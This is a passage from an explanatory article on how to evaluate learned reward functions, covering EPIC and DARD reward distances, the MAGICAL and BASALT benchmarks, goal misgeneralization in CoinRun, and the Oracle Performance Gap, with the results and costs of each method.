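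C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Suppose a corridor has three squares, and the plain reward gives 1 point for reaching the coin on square 3. A hinted reward also adds 2 points for each square moved right and subtracts 2 for each square moved left. For the step from square 1 to square 2, the plain reward gives 0 and the hinted reward gives 2.

Ignore the discount, and average over all three squares as possible destinations. The plain reward averages 1/3 from every square. The hinted reward averages 2⅓ from square 1, 1/3 from square 2, and 1/3 over the whole corridor. The corrected values are therefore identical:

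- Plain: 0 + 1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = −1/3
- Hinted: 2 + 1/3 − 2⅓ − 1/3 = −1/3

The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of corrected rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance:

distance = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

A perfect correlation gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.98 gives 0.1, no correlation gives 0.71, and exactly opposite rewards give 1.

EPIC can detect reward differences that a trained policy doesn't show. In one small grid, two rewards have the same best route as long as every move succeeds, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the rewards favors a longer route away from a cliff.

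Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by following the wrong reward, even if the environment changes. But the limit is loose. With a discount of 0.99 and otherwise favorable assumptions, a distance of 0.05 guarantees only that the agent loses no more than 80 points, in a task where 1 point at every step would add up to 100.

### Why the sample matters

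The guarantee also requires the sample to include the transitions that the best policies would make. The team designed a reward for the maze, called Mirage, to show what can go wrong without them. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward for three samples of behavior, and the scores of new policies in the original maze.

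| Reward | Random moves | Expert play | Mixture of both | New policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks like the best of the three rewards when judged on random or expert play, but it produces the worst policy. Neither sample visits the false goal often enough to affect the correlation. A mixture of the two does, because the expert's moves take the agent around the wall and the random moves then take it to the false goal. The researchers recommend sampling broadly among plausible transitions. They could choose a sample that exposed Mirage's flaw because they already knew where the flaw was.

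A sample can also be too broad. In the corridor, EPIC's averages included a move from square 3 directly to square 1, which the game may not allow. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward network has never been trained on such a transition, so its output there is arbitrary, but that output is still included in EPIC's averages.

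DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), a successor to EPIC, uses a model of the environment to sample next states that are possible or nearly so. One experiment in a simulated arm task compared a reward network trained directly on reward values with one trained on comparisons. Policies trained on the first scored 82.3, and those trained on the second scored 32.8. On a sample of random actions, EPIC put the worse reward slightly closer to the truth (0.165, versus 0.182 for the better one), while DARD ranked them correctly (0.064 for the worse and 0.050 for the better).

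In one task, DARD's distances differed only slightly, although one policy scored less than half as much as the other. In a second task, the distances differed much more (0.110 versus 0.028), but the scores differed only a little (10.8 versus 12.0). The distances are therefore better for ranking rewards within a task than for predicting how much performance an agent will lose.

DARD is also less general than EPIC, because it assumes that the environment's dynamics will stay the same. It is sensitive to noise when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as they often do in robot tasks with short time steps.

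The theory behind EPIC and DARD remains unsettled. In *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022) call both measures ad hoc and report serious pathologies in some settings. The criticism is notable because Gleave helped create EPIC. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is "sound". Roughly, this means that a small distance between two rewards doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible scores. EPIC and DARD are useful additional evidence, but they can't certify a reward.

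### MAGICAL

Some benchmarks deliberately change the environment between the demonstrations and the tests. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) introduces eight tasks in which a simulated robot moves around a flat workspace, usually to push colored blocks. All the demonstrations for a task start from the same arrangement. The tests vary one aspect at a time, such as the positions, colors, shapes or number of the blocks, or the friction. All attempts at a task have the same length.

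With ten demonstrations per task, behavioral cloning and GAIL had the following average scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for doing nothing.

| Method | Original | Positions shifted slightly | New layout | New colors | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

A single average over all the tests would hide that GAIL coped fairly well with new shapes but lost more than two thirds of its score when the layout changed. In one task, where the robot had to remove a block of the wrong color, agents drove forward in much the same arc wherever they started. Training on several tasks at once didn't solve the problem and often made it worse.

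These scores measure policies, not learned rewards. The team also tried an older method that does infer a reward, but couldn't get it to work on most tasks. MAGICAL's variants would suit the two-by-two design, with new policies trained on each variant using a frozen reward.

### BASALT

The BASALT competition used Minecraft, an open-ended building game in which players pursue many different goals. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, chose it because the goals of many standard tasks are evident from the environment. For instance, agents driven only by curiosity score highly in many Atari games because playing badly leaves them stuck or dead.

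BASALT's four tasks are to find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build an animal pen, and build a house in the style of a village. None has a ground-truth reward. People watch videos of two agents in the same newly generated world and choose the better agent, and a rating system turns their choices into scores.

The 2021 competition produced another accurate but unhelpful reward model. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang et al., 2022) reports that the third-placed team's reward model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time in all four tasks, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent. The team left it out of its final entry. The team had labeled clips by rules instead of human judgment, ranking human play above the agent's and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model could therefore have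 succeeded by recognizing human play or elapsed time, much like the Procgen version of T-REX.

In 2022, the winning team's average rating was 0.73. Two expert humans averaged 2.17 and 2.43, and the organizers' behavioral-cloning baseline averaged −0.32. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning entry as a combination of trained networks and hand-written scripts. Two teams that worked on reward models learned from comparisons scored −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the baseline. Because the competition allowed any method, its ranking measures complete agents and is weak evidence of the quality of a learned reward.

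The organizers later released a permanent version that includes nearly 14,000 videos of human play and more than 3,000 human comparisons. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes this version.

### The moved coin

Fresh levels test only the features that the generator varies. In CoinRun, the obstacles change but the coin is always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels with the true reward, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

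An agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the score needs a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.1% of the time. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it 55.5% of the time. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

In the two-by-two design, a learned reward for moving right could therefore have almost no shortfall on ordinary CoinRun levels, whether fixed or fresh. Testing the finished policies with moved coins might not reveal the flaw either, because the policies trained on the true reward also ignore the coin. Researchers have to train the new policies on levels with moved coins, where only the true reward can teach an agent to look for the coin.

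Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents pursue it much more reliably. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, agents kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

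Researchers also have to guess which features to separate. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices are consistent with the training reward, and the researchers could not have discovered the agent's preference for color over shape with a generator that made only yellow lines.

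### Held-out questions that are too similar

A held-out test can also be too close to the training data to reveal much. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested this for language models by training one copy on a benchmark's training questions and another, the "oracle", directly on its test questions. They grade both on the test questions and calculate the Oracle Performance Gap:

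gap = (oracle's score − ordinary model's score) / oracle's score

With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 64.2% on the MATH benchmark when trained on the test questions (the oracle) and 42.0% after ordinary training, a gap of 35% relative to the oracle score. With RL, the oracle scored 74.00% and the ordinarily trained model scored 74.04%, so training on the test questions gave no advantage. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, the gap with RL stayed between −0.8% and 1.1%.

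Chen and colleagues conclude that a test question is no longer informative just because the model hasn't seen it. A less worrying explanation for their result is that RL may teach skills that transfer well to similar questions. RL on a tenth of the training questions raised the MATH score from 68.8% to 73.6%, nearly as much as RL on all of them. The training may therefore have mostly brought out abilities the model already had, which would leave an oracle little to gain. Earlier evidence that Qwen models have memorized many MATH problems makes this benchmark even harder to interpret.

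The team's other tests give better evidence of narrow learning. They trained the model on 2,000 similar problems and tested it on five sets of 80 that were increasingly different. Accuracy rose by 7.25 points on the most similar set and fell by 2.5 points on the least similar. That fall amounts to only two problems, but the gains shrank steadily from set to set. When the researchers replaced a familiar mathematical rule in each problem with an invented one, the RL-trained model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. An untrained model might struggle with invented rules too, so this drop isn't necessarily due to RL.

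Held-out comparisons for reward models have the same weakness when they share the training data's shortcuts.

### Costs and the best single check

The two-by-two design requires a lot of compute. With five policies per condition, it takes 20 training runs, or 500 million steps at Procgen's usual 25 million per policy. Half of these runs use the ground-truth reward, so researchers can reuse them for every learned reward they later test on the same levels.

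EPIC takes far less computation. In a simple task where a point moves along a line, Gleave and colleagues calculated a rough set of distances in 17 seconds and a more precise set in under two hours. But EPIC requires the true reward or a trusted substitute, and DARD also requires a model of the environment. An Oracle Performance Gap requires an additional training run on the test questions for each method.

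Human judgment takes the most time. The 2022 BASALT competition used 3,049 valid comparisons from 65 workers, and the 2021 organizers recommended allowing at least three months for evaluation. Moving a coin in a test environment takes little computing, but someone first has to suspect that its position matters.

If only one check is possible, training a new policy on the frozen reward in fresh levels and scoring it against the ground truth is the most informative. A high score means a policy can learn the task from the reward without help from memorized levels or continuing feedback. A null-reward baseline is simpler, but it can only show that a benchmark is too easy, not that a particular reward is good. The fresh levels should vary the goal's position and appearance as well as the obstacles, because otherwise a reward for moving right could still pass.

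A low score is harder to interpret. In the invented example, a score of 3 on fresh levels could mean that the learned reward is bad or that the levels are very hard. The next step is to train a policy on the true reward and test it on the same levels, unless someone has already published a comparable result. A score of 8 from that policy would point to the learned reward as the problem.
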